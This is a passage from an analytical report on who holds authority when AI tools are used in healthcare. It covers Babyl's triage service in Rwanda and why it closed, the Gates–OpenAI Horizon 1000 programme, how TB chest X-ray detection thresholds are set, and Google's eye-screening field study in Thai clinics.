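Babyl's early publicity gave the AI a leading role. The 2018 press release presented a chatbot that would put "the power of a doctor's brain" on a mobile phone and provide medical advice as well as triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care and who should provide it). Becker's Hospital Review described a chatbot that assessed the problem and either recommended treatment or booked a remote physician. A system that gave some patients treatment advice without a clinician would come close to Brown and Yamoah's autonomous diagnostic agent.

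Most patients cannot have encountered such a system, because only about 10% of people in Rwanda had smartphones, according to the former team, and the service reached everyone else through numbered menus and phone calls. The government announced in 2020 that a medical practitioner would phone the patient and carry out triage with AI support. Lovell reports in *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* that the call-centre tool arrived only the following year. It collected information about symptoms and helped the nurse choose where to send the patient. Shivon Byamukama, who ran Babyl in Rwanda, described it as placing doctors' brains "in the hands of our nurses".

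Nurses made most of the decisions. In Babyl's records, triage nurses handled 44% of consultations, senior nurses 26% and general practitioners 30%. The triage nurse decided whether a patient would speak to a doctor, speak to a senior nurse or travel to a health facility. An AI tool that influenced this choice could therefore substantially affect a patient's care without making a diagnosis.

The former team cites a World Economic Forum finding that the tool helped nurses work more efficiently and decide more quickly. The nurses may have decided faster because they had better information, or because automation bias had led them to stop questioning the tool. To tell which, we would need to know how often nurses overrode the tool's suggestions and whether they were right to, as the Kenyan researchers measured for red alerts.

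Babylon also took its software into public health centres, using a Gates Foundation grant described in mHealth Spot's *Babylon to help digitally transform Rwanda's health centers*. *Our Work Driving Efficiency in Rwandan Health Centers*, also by the former team, explains how the software worked. Patients entered their symptoms on a tablet before seeing anyone. The software rated the urgency of each case, suggested likely conditions to the clinician and ordered the queue, so staff no longer sorted patients by hand.

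This tool had more practical authority than the one in the call centre. The clinician could reject a suggested condition after talking to the patient, but if the software wrongly ranked a patient as routine, that patient waited longer and the clinician had little reason to notice. The former team estimates that the kiosks saved five minutes a visit and let centres see 25% more patients. If the estimate is right, that is a substantial gain for a crowded health centre, but it does not show whether the software prioritised the right patients.

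### A voluntary framework for the software

Rwanda had binding rules for Babyl's doctors and a licence that limited what the service could treat, but the main published safeguard for the AI was voluntary. This was *Chatbots RESET* (2020), a framework that the World Economic Forum wrote with companies, academics and government representatives. It contains ten principles and 75 recommended actions for developers, health providers and regulators. Under the framework, patients should know whether they are talking to a machine and be able to make their own decisions about treatment. A person or group in the organisation should be accountable for the chatbot, and someone should be able to audit its recommendations.

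The framework sorts chatbots into four risk types, according to how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output affects the decision. A chatbot that checks symptoms and gives generic advice about the next step is Type II, or moderate risk. One that offers a diagnosis or a specific next step is Type III, or high risk. Each action in the framework is optional, suggested or required, depending on the type, but the framework is voluntary, so a company that skips a "required" action breaks no law. Babyl's call-centre tool could be either Type II or Type III, depending on whether "choose this triage path" counts as generic or specific advice. The kiosk software, which suggested likely conditions, looks more like Type III.

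The forum and its partner in Kigali, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, tried the framework on Babyl's triage tool. HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) dates the pilot to November 2021 and lists safety, accountability and transparency as the principles it covered. Crystal Rugege, who led the Kigali centre, said the pilot mattered because the service would eventually reach most of the population through community-based insurance.

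The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* presents such "soft governance" as a way to adopt the technology quickly where regulations lag behind. The argument has some merit, since a ministry that waited for a complete law on medical AI might have waited years, and a company that answers a structured list of safety questions has at least had to think about them. But the pilot report describes the framework's use as questions and answers with the service provider, so it relies heavily on Babyl's account of its own conduct, and nobody had the power to withdraw the tool because of a bad answer.

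The framework's ten principles also don't cover what should happen if the supplier runs out of money, which turned out to be the danger that mattered. The accountability principle assumes that the organisation will still exist to hold someone accountable.

### Good consultations, poor connections

The best evidence on the quality of Babyl's care comes from a study by Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues, who trained 131 healthy Rwandans to describe either malaria or a common cold from a fixed script. Between June 2022 and February 2023, they made 1,071 calls to Babyl and 1,461 visits to 81 health facilities. Because clinicians in both settings were given the same cases, the researchers could compare the care without the bias that would arise if healthier or better-educated patients preferred the phone.

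For malaria, clinicians correctly ordered a test about equally often by phone and in person. For a cold, Babyl's clinicians correctly avoided unnecessary drugs and tests nearly 30 percentage points more often than those in the facilities, or about three times as often. They also asked more questions, though their consultations were about 30% shorter, and their patients waited over an hour less.

Part of the explanation is patients' influence over prescriptions. In a random quarter of visits, the actor asked for an unnecessary antibiotic. Face to face, the request raised the chance of getting it by 18 percentage points for malaria and 7 for a cold. By phone it made no difference, and clinicians who worked in both settings reported feeling less pressure to agree to such requests by phone. Distance seems to have given clinicians more practical authority over prescriptions and patients less,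 in this case to the patients' benefit.

Babyl's clinicians had more training than those in the facilities, but the difference in quality remained after the researchers allowed for this. The study covered two conditions, which the researchers chose partly because a clinician can treat them remotely. Because the patients were healthy actors, it could not measure how often a phone service misses meningitis. Babyl's call centre was using the AI tool by then, but the study compared telephone care with clinic care, so it does not show how much of the advantage, if any, came from the software.

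The problems began after the call. In 24% of cases, the actor went to a health facility and couldn't find a Babyl agent to redeem the code. Facility staff often encouraged the actor to start again with a consultation there, so they could in effect replace the Kigali clinician's decision with their own.

Furere and colleagues explain why those staff had little attachment to Babyl. Between October 2022 and January 2023, they spoke to 192 people linked to 12 health centres in ten districts. They interviewed 32 staff and Babyl agents individually and held focus groups with the other 160 people, some of whom had never used the service. Two of the researchers, Jeanine Condo and James Humuza, also worked on the study with actors.

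Health centre staff could not see Babyl's consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred", one provider said. Babyl clinicians sometimes prescribed medicines that were out of stock, and nurses never learned how a case ended. Managers didn't know who was responsible when something went wrong. Patients blamed the agents, who could do little about it. Everyone over 50 in the study needed an agent's help to register, yet five of the 12 centres had no agent.

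The former Babyl team, however, says that referrals included consultation notes so that the receiving facility knew what the patient had already discussed. Perhaps the system could send notes but they did not reliably reach the nurse, or perhaps some centres received them and these 12 did not. The researchers did not choose the centres at random, and the paper is careless with numbers (18 health care providers in one table and 12 in another). Even so, the staff who received the referrals are better witnesses to what arrived.

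This matters for authority because a nurse who cannot see the diagnosis cannot check it. She hands over drugs on the instruction of a clinician she can't question, and the clinician never hears what she noticed, although both are licensed. The 2020 announcement had promised electronic records and better coordination between Babyl and the public facilities, but Furere and colleagues found that Babyl's service ran in parallel with the facilities' own.

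Providers said that Babyl relieved them of simple cases. Two of the same researchers and others tried to measure this by comparing monthly case counts at Rwanda's health facilities before, during and after Babyl's national service, which began in 2019. They estimated that when the service began, monthly counts immediately fell by 1,055 for respiratory infections and 246 for malaria. After it closed, the counts for the five conditions they studied began to rise again, by one to ten cases each month.

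Babyl cannot have caused a drop of that size on its own. The study's table of results, *Interrupted time series regression for respiratory infections* (2026), starts from a level of about 1,400 cases a month. The national total is closer to 500,000, according to the ministry figures that Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues cite, so the table probably gives an average per health centre. With about 500 centres, a fall of 1,055 in each would mean half a million fewer respiratory cases a month. Babyl averaged about 70,000 consultations a month for all conditions. The COVID-19 pandemic, which kept people at home and slowed the spread of other infections, began a year after the national service and could explain much of the rest. Babyl probably did treat some patients who would otherwise have gone to clinics, but this study doesn't show how many.

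### Why it stopped

Most press reports and *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* say Babyl closed because its parent company ran out of money, but Furere and colleagues write that the service halted in September 2023 "for system redesign".

The dates support the first account. Babylon lost $221 million in 2022, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted it at the end of June 2023. In August it closed its American operations, a rescue merger collapsed and, according to ICTworks, it filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation). Babyl was still telling patients that month that it was open from Monday to Saturday while it looked for investors. allAfrica reported that a former employee said Babyl's last day was around 7 September and staff had been out of work since. The ministry was still talking then about how to keep the service going, which would be odd if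 it had planned a pause.

"Redesign" better describes what the government did next. Irembo, a Rwandan company, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, according to a footnote by Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues. Furere and colleagues write that their findings are informing the redesign of Rwanda's digital health strategy. One of them worked at Irembo and another at RSSB, so they were well placed to know about these plans but also had reason to describe the interruption as part of them.

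Their paper also argues that poor integration, missing agents and dependence on donors contributed to the closure. The interviews cannot establish this, because they ended more than seven months before the closure and the complaints would have been the same if Babylon had been well funded. The complaints may help explain why nobody rescued the Rwandan business after its parent failed, since a service that health centres valued more would have had more support. The argument about funding is more convincing. Babyl was busy and insurance paid for consultations, yet it still needed outside investors to survive without Babylon.

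### What the state could do

The EastAfrican reports that the health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Byamukama on 7 August 2023 to draw up a contingency plan. Babylon had been in visible difficulty for months, and the service stopped about a month later. The ministry told people to seek treatment at their nearest health facility and repeated the advice after the service stopped.

This fallback worked better than it might have because Babyl ran alongside the health centres and never replaced them, so they were still open and staffed when it closed. That slightly weakens the criticism of Babyl's design. Its patients mostly had short illnesses, so few were likely to be halfway through long treatment, and many of its clinicians worked there part-time and had other jobs. If Rwanda had moved its diabetes care to Babyl, as some patients in the interviews wanted, a sudden closure would have been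 much more dangerous. Even so, the centres had to absorb roughly a tenth of the country's outpatient consultations, and about 600 people stood to lose their jobs.

Records were the weaker point. The government had announced in 2020 that Babyl's platform would, over time, compile electronic medical records for a large proportion of the population. Health centre staff couldn't open those records while the company was running, so when it closed they had no records to consult for patients Babyl had treated. It is unclear who held the records after September 2023. Irembo's takeover may have included them, but they would not help patients unless nurses could see them.

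A government can protect itself against this kind of failure in the contract. It can require the company to send a regular copy of every consultation to the national record system, to give several months' notice before closing, and to let the ministry take over the phone lines and staff if the company becomes insolvent. It can also ask the company to deposit its software with a third party and keep a reserve fund for wages. The 2020 announcement mentions none of these terms, though announcements seldom cover such details. The minister was still working out a contingency plan in August 2023, which is stronger evidence that Rwanda had nothing ready to use.

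Of these protections, a right to compensation is worth very little if the company is bankrupt. The ministry would have most needed money for the nurses' salaries and access to the records. The AI software would probably have been the easiest thing to do without, because Babyl's nurses had carried out triage before it arrived. If the ministry had come to depend on software for triage, which the kiosks were beginning to make more likely, it would also have needed engineers who understood Babylon's program and the right to keep running it.

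The closure also left patients with fewer people to hold to account. Someone harmed by bad advice in July 2023 could still complain to the professional council, because a clinician's licence does not depend on her employer. But the company that had trained her, chosen her software and kept the record of the call had closed. The insurer had paid for the consultation but taken no part in it. RSSB and the ministry had chosen Babyl on behalf of millions of insured people, and advocates of democratic control want citizens to have a say in choices of this kind.

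### Horizon 1000

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation returned to Rwanda with OpenAI as its new partner. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* announced that the two would commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, aiming to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI calls the program, which starts in Rwanda, a pilot in support of African leaders. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). Adegoke's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (2026) notes that the launch came about a year after the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID, which makes any new health funding harder to refuse.

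When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed Horizon 1000 first. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports that he argued Africa should have AI from the early stages of its development, and warned that the health gap will widen if rich countries benefit first. In September the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026).

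Some of Babyl's problems look less likely to recur. Fortune (2026) describes a plan to equip existing clinics with AI tools, so the same nurse could examine the patient, use the tool and hand over the drugs, without having to guess what someone in Kigali had decided. Rwanda also has more of its own infrastructure than it had in 2020. Its National Health Intelligence Centre, which opened in April 2025, uses real-time health data and AI to improve services (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre*, 2026). If the new tools write their records into systems that the ministry controls, those records will remain available if a supplier leaves.

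Spread evenly, Horizon 1000's $50 million comes to $50,000 a clinic, and part of that is technology and support instead of cash. The foundation is far less likely than Babylon to go bankrupt, but a donor can also leave simply because a programme ends. Furere and colleagues concluded from Babyl that the health system itself must have a lasting way to pay. For Horizon 1000, that means settling before 2028 who will pay for the models, the connections and the training when the grant runs out. If clinics have reorganised their work around the tools by then, the ministry will have a weak negotiating position.

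The supplier's influence may also be harder to see. Babylon employed the nurses, so its failure was obvious at once. OpenAI would supply a model that somebody else builds into a clinic tool, as it does at Penda, and could change or retire that model without any clinic closing. A clinic that owned the tool's instructions and the patient records could switch to another model, but a Rwandan health centre would need the ministry, or a local company such as Irembo, to hold them for it. Irembo already works for the ministry on other systems, including the platform for licensing health facilities that it announced in 2024.

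Each country will have to settle approval and responsibility for itself. Kenya's device regulator decided that Penda's tool fell outside its remit, so a Kenyan clinic could infer little about its own position from a Rwandan approval. Within Rwanda, the answer may also differ between nurses in health centres and community health workers. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a separate LLM tool that researchers are testing for the community health workers. Each clinic's agreement needs to name who can suspend the tool, who keeps the records and who answers to a patient after the supplier has left. Nsanzimana, the minister who had a month to plan for Babyl's closure, was still in office when Gates toured the Health Intelligence Centre in July 2026.

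## Tuberculosis screening: software that reads chest X-rays

Penda's clinical officers could overrule AI Consult, and a clinician spoke to every patient who used Babyl by phone. In tuberculosis screening, software often reads chest X-rays in place of a doctor, a use the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended since 2021.

Tuberculosis is curable, but health services first have to find the people who have it. They missed 3.1 million of the estimated 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2022, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024). Chest X-rays reveal many cases that questions about coughs and fevers miss, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists to read them. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software is meant to make up for this shortage by giving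 each X-ray a score.

### From X-ray to treatment

A typical screening programme has five steps:

1. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray, often in a van or truck, and checks that the image is usable. Staff also ask about symptoms such as a long cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss.
2. The software gives the X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 depending on the product. A higher score means that the lungs look more like those of someone with tuberculosis.
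3. The software compares the score with the operating threshold.
4. People who score above the threshold give a sample of sputum (mucus from the lungs). A laboratory tests it for the bacteria, usually with a rapid molecular test called Xpert. Many programmes also test anyone with symptoms, whatever the score.
5. A clinician considers the result and decides whether to start treatment.

The software takes over the second and third steps. In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) described this as replacing the "decision step involving a trained radiologist". The draft left radiographers responsible for taking a good image and spotting anything that might mislead the software, such as an implant. It excluded products that only assist a human reader, as clinical decision support does.

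The software has the most power over people without symptoms. Someone with a cough may get a sputum test even with a low score, but someone without symptoms who scores below the threshold goes home, and nobody looks at their X-ray unless a radiologist is on site. In these cases the software comes close to meeting Brown and Yamoah's three conditions for an autonomous diagnostic agent, although it never makes a diagnosis. No later step catches a case the software misses, whereas a laboratory test will usually correct a false positive.

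### What WHO recommends

WHO's 2021 guidelines state that computer-aided detection (CAD) software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays. The recommendation covers both screening and triage for people aged 15 and older, in populations where WHO recommends tuberculosis screening. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It kept the recommendation in a 2025 guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses.

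WHO's original decision rested on the accuracy of three products. By 2025, all three had new versions and many competitors had entered the market. WHO therefore invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent assessment, and six products met its standards, according to the June 2025 announcement republished in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The age limit remains, so under WHO's advice a clinic could not use the software on the feverish three-year-old. WHO also still expects people who screen positive to have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

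WHO has never set one threshold score for everyone. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at WHO, explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* that WHO's guidance asks each programme to choose what share of cases it wants to find, then check on local patients which score achieves it. A ministry that buys an approved product therefore still has to choose the threshold that determines who gets tested. The 2024 draft also left ministries and programme managers to establish whether the software improves care in their own population.

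### South Africa's mobile clinics

South Africa has used CAD on a large scale. Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*) used CAD4TB to screen 9,914 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, where HIV is common. They set a low threshold of 25 during the pilot to find as many cases as possible, and referred anyone who scored above it or had symptoms.

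Laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people (1%). Of these, 78 had no symptoms and gave sputum only because of the score the software gave their X-rays. This is strong evidence for the software, because screening by symptoms would have missed them. A radiologist who did not know the test results judged 19 of the 99 X-rays normal. The software version used in the field found as many cases as the radiologist but raised more false alarms. The next version matched the radiologist on both measures.

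By December 2024, a South African programme with 33 mobile clinics had covered more than 450,000 people using AI-assisted X-rays. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) still used these Stop TB Partnership figures in November 2026, though the total has presumably grown since 2024.

South African law is clearer about the people who read X-rays than about the software. The Health Professions Council registers both doctors and radiographers, and their right to interpret an image depends on their scope of practice. In practice, radiologists are not the only people who read X-rays for tuberculosis. In the national survey of 2017 to 2019, medical officers, who are doctors but need not be specialists, decided which X-rays looked abnormal. Software has no scope of practice, and Apiko and Musoni (2025), in *Realising the potential of AI for diagnostics in Africa*, cite an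 analysis of medical-device laws in 12 African countries, including South Africa, that found no mention of AI or algorithms in any law's definition of a device.

It is unclear whether a referral based only on a software score legally counts as reading an X-ray. The question matters less for people with high scores, because a clinician decides on their treatment after a laboratory test. For people with low scores, it is possible that no licensed person has judged the X-ray normal.

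### Ten thousand people, two thresholds

A threshold's sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis who score above it, and its specificity is the share of people without tuberculosis who score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

Qin and colleagues tested 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in the South African survey, of whom 258 had tuberculosis. For version 7 of CAD4TB, a threshold of 3 out of 100 gave a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 55.7%. Raising the threshold to 12 lowered sensitivity to 81.0% and raised specificity to 70.6%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2%) have tuberculosis, and assumes that everyone above the threshold gives a sample.

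| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 12 |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis sent for a test | 180 | 162 |
| People with tuberculosis missed | 20 | 38 |
| People without tuberculosis sent for a test | 4,341 | 2,881 |
| Total confirmatory tests | 4,521 | 3,043 |

The higher threshold requires 1,478 fewer tests but misses 18 more people with tuberculosis. The lower threshold therefore uses about 82 extra tests to find each extra case. If a test cost $10, that would be about $820 a case. Some programmes would consider this good value, because each untreated person may become seriously ill and infect others. A programme with one overworked laboratory may be unable to run the extra tests even if it has the money.

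The choice of threshold also depends on how common tuberculosis is. At the 1% prevalence found in KwaZulu-Natal, the lower threshold would use about 167 tests for each extra case found. If the 450,000 people screened by South Africa's mobile clinics had resembled those in the table, raising the threshold from 3 to 12 would have saved about 66,500 tests and missed about 800 more cases.

The choice of product can matter as much as the choice of threshold. At the same sensitivity of 89.9%, Lunit's software had a specificity of 67.7%. It would also miss 20 people but need only 3,345 tests, about 1,200 fewer than CAD4TB at a threshold of 3. A programme would have to compare that saving with the price of the licence. Sometimes the budget determines the threshold. Qin and colleagues also considered a programme that could test only 10% of people, where even Lunit, the best performer, found only 75%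 of cases.

These figures come from people who had symptoms or whose X-rays a doctor had judged abnormal. Qin and colleagues expect both sensitivity and specificity to be lower in the general population. They are probably right about sensitivity, because the survey did not test people who had clear X-rays and no symptoms, some of whom will have had tuberculosis. Specificity could well be higher, since healthy people with clear lungs should be the easiest for the software to classify correctly. A real programme might therefore need fewer tests than the table suggests but miss more cases.

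Cheaper tests would make a low threshold easier to afford. WHO's latest guidelines on tuberculosis diagnosis add tests that staff can run near the patient, tongue swabs for people who can't produce sputum, and pooling, in which a laboratory tests several people's samples together.

### Who sets the threshold

Vendors often suggest a starting threshold. Some recommend 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, but at that threshold the sensitivity of the products tested in South Africa ranged from below 50% to 89%. WHO and its partners publish a toolkit for setting a local threshold, but using it requires a full research study. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, consider this impractical for some programmes. A programme without researchers may well accept the vendor's threshold.

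Carnimeo and colleagues describe a simpler way to set the referral threshold, which the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before MSF introduced the CAD4TB software, radiologists at its screening site referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test on the basis of their X-rays. The team then ran the same X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have produced the same number of referrals. The team chose 25 to find slightly more cases.

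MSF could screen up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could take only 30 samples a day from people the software referred. In the first two weeks, the software referred 33 of 88 people, a rate that would have exceeded the laboratory's limit on a full day of screening, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The evidence for the change was thin, since three fewer referrals would have kept the rate within the limit, but the team could easily have reversed it.

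In July 2023 the team raised the threshold again, to 32. It calculated that this would have missed seven of 340 confirmed cases and saved 402 tests, which it considered acceptable. CAD4TB's manufacturer recommended 60, which would have saved 1,579 tests, but the team rejected that threshold because it would have missed 88 cases (26%). The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that counts only the cases lost by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. The true number of missed cases would have been higher at either 32 or 60, because the team tested few people who scored below 28.

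MSF bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them, so the laboratory could test more samples. A health department without that money could only have raised the threshold for testing. Because the charity both paid for the screening and ran it, it had practical authority over who got a test, though it worked with the Manila Health Department, whose laboratories tested the samples.

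Staff could sometimes overrule the software. One staff member was glad that a radiologist could refer a patient despite a low score. Another wanted "the power… to have the patient tested" when a low score looked wrong, but conceded that this would use resources, "so maybe not". Others accepted some missed cases because they expected people with tuberculosis to develop lasting symptoms and come back. That is a fair point about a slow disease, but it is weaker in Tondo, where many people move away for work and an untreated person can infect others in the meantime.

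The team interviewed health workers and officials while it adjusted the threshold. Residents gave their views of the technology in a separate study, Carnimeo's *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), and some doubted its reliability. They could have been asked more directly how many missed cases are acceptable to save a given number of tests. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond overall accuracy* that this is a value judgement and that affected communities should take part in it.

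Elsewhere, too, the people running a project have usually chosen the threshold score. In KwaZulu-Natal, the research team chose it. In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, 2025) asked for sputum from anyone who scored above 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, partly to learn how many cases occur among people with low scores, which a higher threshold would have hidden.

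### One threshold, different patients

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another, even with the same software. In an earlier evaluation of CAD4TB version 7, a threshold of 50 detected about 90% of cases. In Qin and colleagues' South African sample, it would have detected only 64%, which means missing 72 of the 200 cases in the example of 10,000 people. The difference can come from the patients, the X-ray machine or the way the programme recruits people.

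A single threshold gives different results for different groups, most clearly for people who have had tuberculosis before. The disease leaves scars that the software can mistake for active illness. In South Africa, Qin and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.5, qXR, an Indian product, correctly cleared 87% of people without current tuberculosis who had never had the disease, but only 37% of those who had. The software would send the rest for a test.

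Raising the threshold for former patients only partly solves this. Qin and colleagues calculated that qXR could use a threshold of 0.34 for them and 0.14 for everyone else while finding 90% of cases in both groups. But it would then clear only 33% of former patients without current disease. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one, or taking a fuller history. Both options return some of the decision to a person, and the first is possible only if the clinic kept the old image.

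The evidence on HIV is less consistent. Advanced HIV can make tuberculosis look less typical on an X-ray, so the software may miss cases. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the sensitivity of older versions of CAD4TB and qXR was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV, while Lunit's software showed no clear difference. In a Zambian study they describe, sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it. Neither South African study found a significant difference, but Qin and colleagues had only 65 people with both HIV and confirmed tuberculosis, too few to rule out a gap like the one in Zambia.

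A low score is therefore a poor reason to refuse a test to someone with HIV. WHO recommends a molecular test and a urine test together for people with HIV who have symptoms, are seriously ill or have advanced disease. Chen and colleagues conclude that the software must not restrict these patients' access to laboratory testing.

Programmes may gain little by setting a different threshold for each group. Chen and colleagues report that separate thresholds by age and sex in Uganda raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. In the example of 10,000 people, that would find about four more cases. Staff would also have to manage a table of thresholds, which makes mistakes more likely.

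All these comparisons depend on testing some people with low scores, which few routine programmes do. In Lesotho, different assumptions about people without a test result changed the estimated prevalence from 0.83% to 2.72%, according to Chen and colleagues. They recommend testing a random sample of people below the threshold. Without this sample, a programme can't count the people it has missed. Those people also can't easily hold anyone accountable, because a person who falls ill months after a reassuring result has little reason to suspect the threshold.

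### When the vendor updates the software

A software update can change who gets a test even if the threshold stays the same. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of Lunit's software on the same X-rays, in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 with the newer version. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. Among the 9,800 people without tuberculosis in the earlier example, the number sent for an unnecessary test would rise from about 5,300 to about 7,500. A laboratory already at capacity could not process the extra tests.

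Resetting the threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but the newer version was then not significantly better than the old one at avoiding false alarms. Other updates have improved performance, as with CAD4TB in KwaZulu-Natal, so refusing every update would also harm patients.

The Lunit change would have been hard to miss, because the laboratory would have received many more samples. An update that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. Referrals would fall and staff might welcome the lighter workload, while more people with tuberculosis went home untested.

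Chen and colleagues propose treating a software update as a change to a medical intervention. The programme would keep using the old version while running the new one in the background on the same X-rays, then reset the threshold, check that the laboratory could handle the referrals, and record who approved the switch. It would also be able to return to the old version. They accept that not every programme has the resources for all this, and suggest that those without them keep a log of software versions, count referrals regularly and occasionally test people with low scores. Nobody has yet tested the full procedure in a working programme.

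WHO's 2024 draft would require manufacturers to list each software version mentioned in their evidence, describe what had changed and justify relying on studies of an older version. That would help a regulator judge the product, but it would not give a clinic in Limpopo a threshold to use.

The programme also needs the power to delay an update, and whether it has that power depends on how it buys and runs the software. Nguyen and colleagues list several kinds of contract, including payment for each X-ray read, a licence for each device, and bundles. A program on a laptop in a mobile clinic can keep running unchanged if the licence allows it. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, it could in principle change the scores at every clinic overnight. The programme would then need a written agreement that the old version will stay available until programme staff have tested the new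 one and reset the threshold.

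## Thailand: eye screening run by nurses

From December 2018, patients in Thailand could be sent to a distant specialist only because Google's eye-screening software couldn't grade a photograph of their eyes. A field study published in 2020 made the episode famous, and critics still cite it. Agyei uses it as one of four documented cases of unclear responsibility. The study's description of the software and clinics is now more than six years old, and Google has since licensed the software to a Thai company.

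The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents most of the blindness the disease can cause. The South China Morning Post's *Google launches AI health service in Thailand* reports that Thailand made screening a national health indicator in 2015, and that the country has about 1,400 eye doctors for 5 million people with diabetes. About 200 of these doctors are retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. If the 200 specialists graded all of those screenings, each would have about 15,000 patients a year.

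### Before the software

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the deep learning system was introduced. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes, looked at the images and sent them to an ophthalmologist (eye doctor) or retina specialist, usually elsewhere, who decided whether the patient needed an examination. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to say how severe it was. One nurse said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

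Nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and results came back one to two weeks later. MIT Technology Review reports that the whole process could take up to ten weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message, and the specialist replied within days or occasionally hours. These nurses therefore had practical authority over how quickly a patient got a grade, though nurses had no formal authority over the grade itself.

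Several nurses complained that doctors at their own clinics dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us"), and thought that a matching result from the AI would prove them right. They also hoped to learn from the software.

### A result while the patient waits

Google's software could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. It recommended whether to refer the patient, so a nurse could refer someone with a positive result without waiting for a specialist. Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

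Beede's team visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients' eyes, while a separate study measured the software's accuracy in patients who had agreed to take part. The team was judging its own company's product, so its criticisms are more convincing than its praise.

The main problem was image quality. Google had trained the software on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones, because a confident grade from a bad image could be wrong. But the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. The share of patients affected may have been higher, since a patient usually needs a photograph of each eye.

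Slow internet connections added to the delays because the software ran on remote servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With two photographs per patient, one connection could handle 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

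### Why a nurse could not overrule a rejection

The study's original rules required automatic referral to an ophthalmologist for every patient with an ungradable image. A nurse who believed the eye was healthy could retake the photograph or try to edit it, and some nurses lost time doing so. If the software still rejected the image, the nurse could not stop the referral.

This caution had a medical reason, because a blur or dark patch in an image can hide the diseased part of the retina, and a nurse can't confirm that the hidden area is healthy. Nurses had also never had the right to make the final decision, and their skill at reading images varied.

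Under the old system, an experienced specialist could allow for bad lighting and might still be able to read a poor photograph. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede notes that clinicians differ on which images are good enough, depending on their equipment and experience. The software replaced that judgement with a fixed quality standard that Google had chosen and the nurse could not adjust, much like the operating threshold in tuberculosis screening.

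Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company developing a similar AI system, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time. In his view, an AI system has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of rejecting it. The Thai nurses had taken part in such a process, though a slow one, when they messaged a specialist about an eye that worried them.

### Who bore the cost of a referral

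Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work and finding transport. They also had to worry about a disease that nobody had found. Under the old system, a patient with healthy eyes might only have had to wait for an email.

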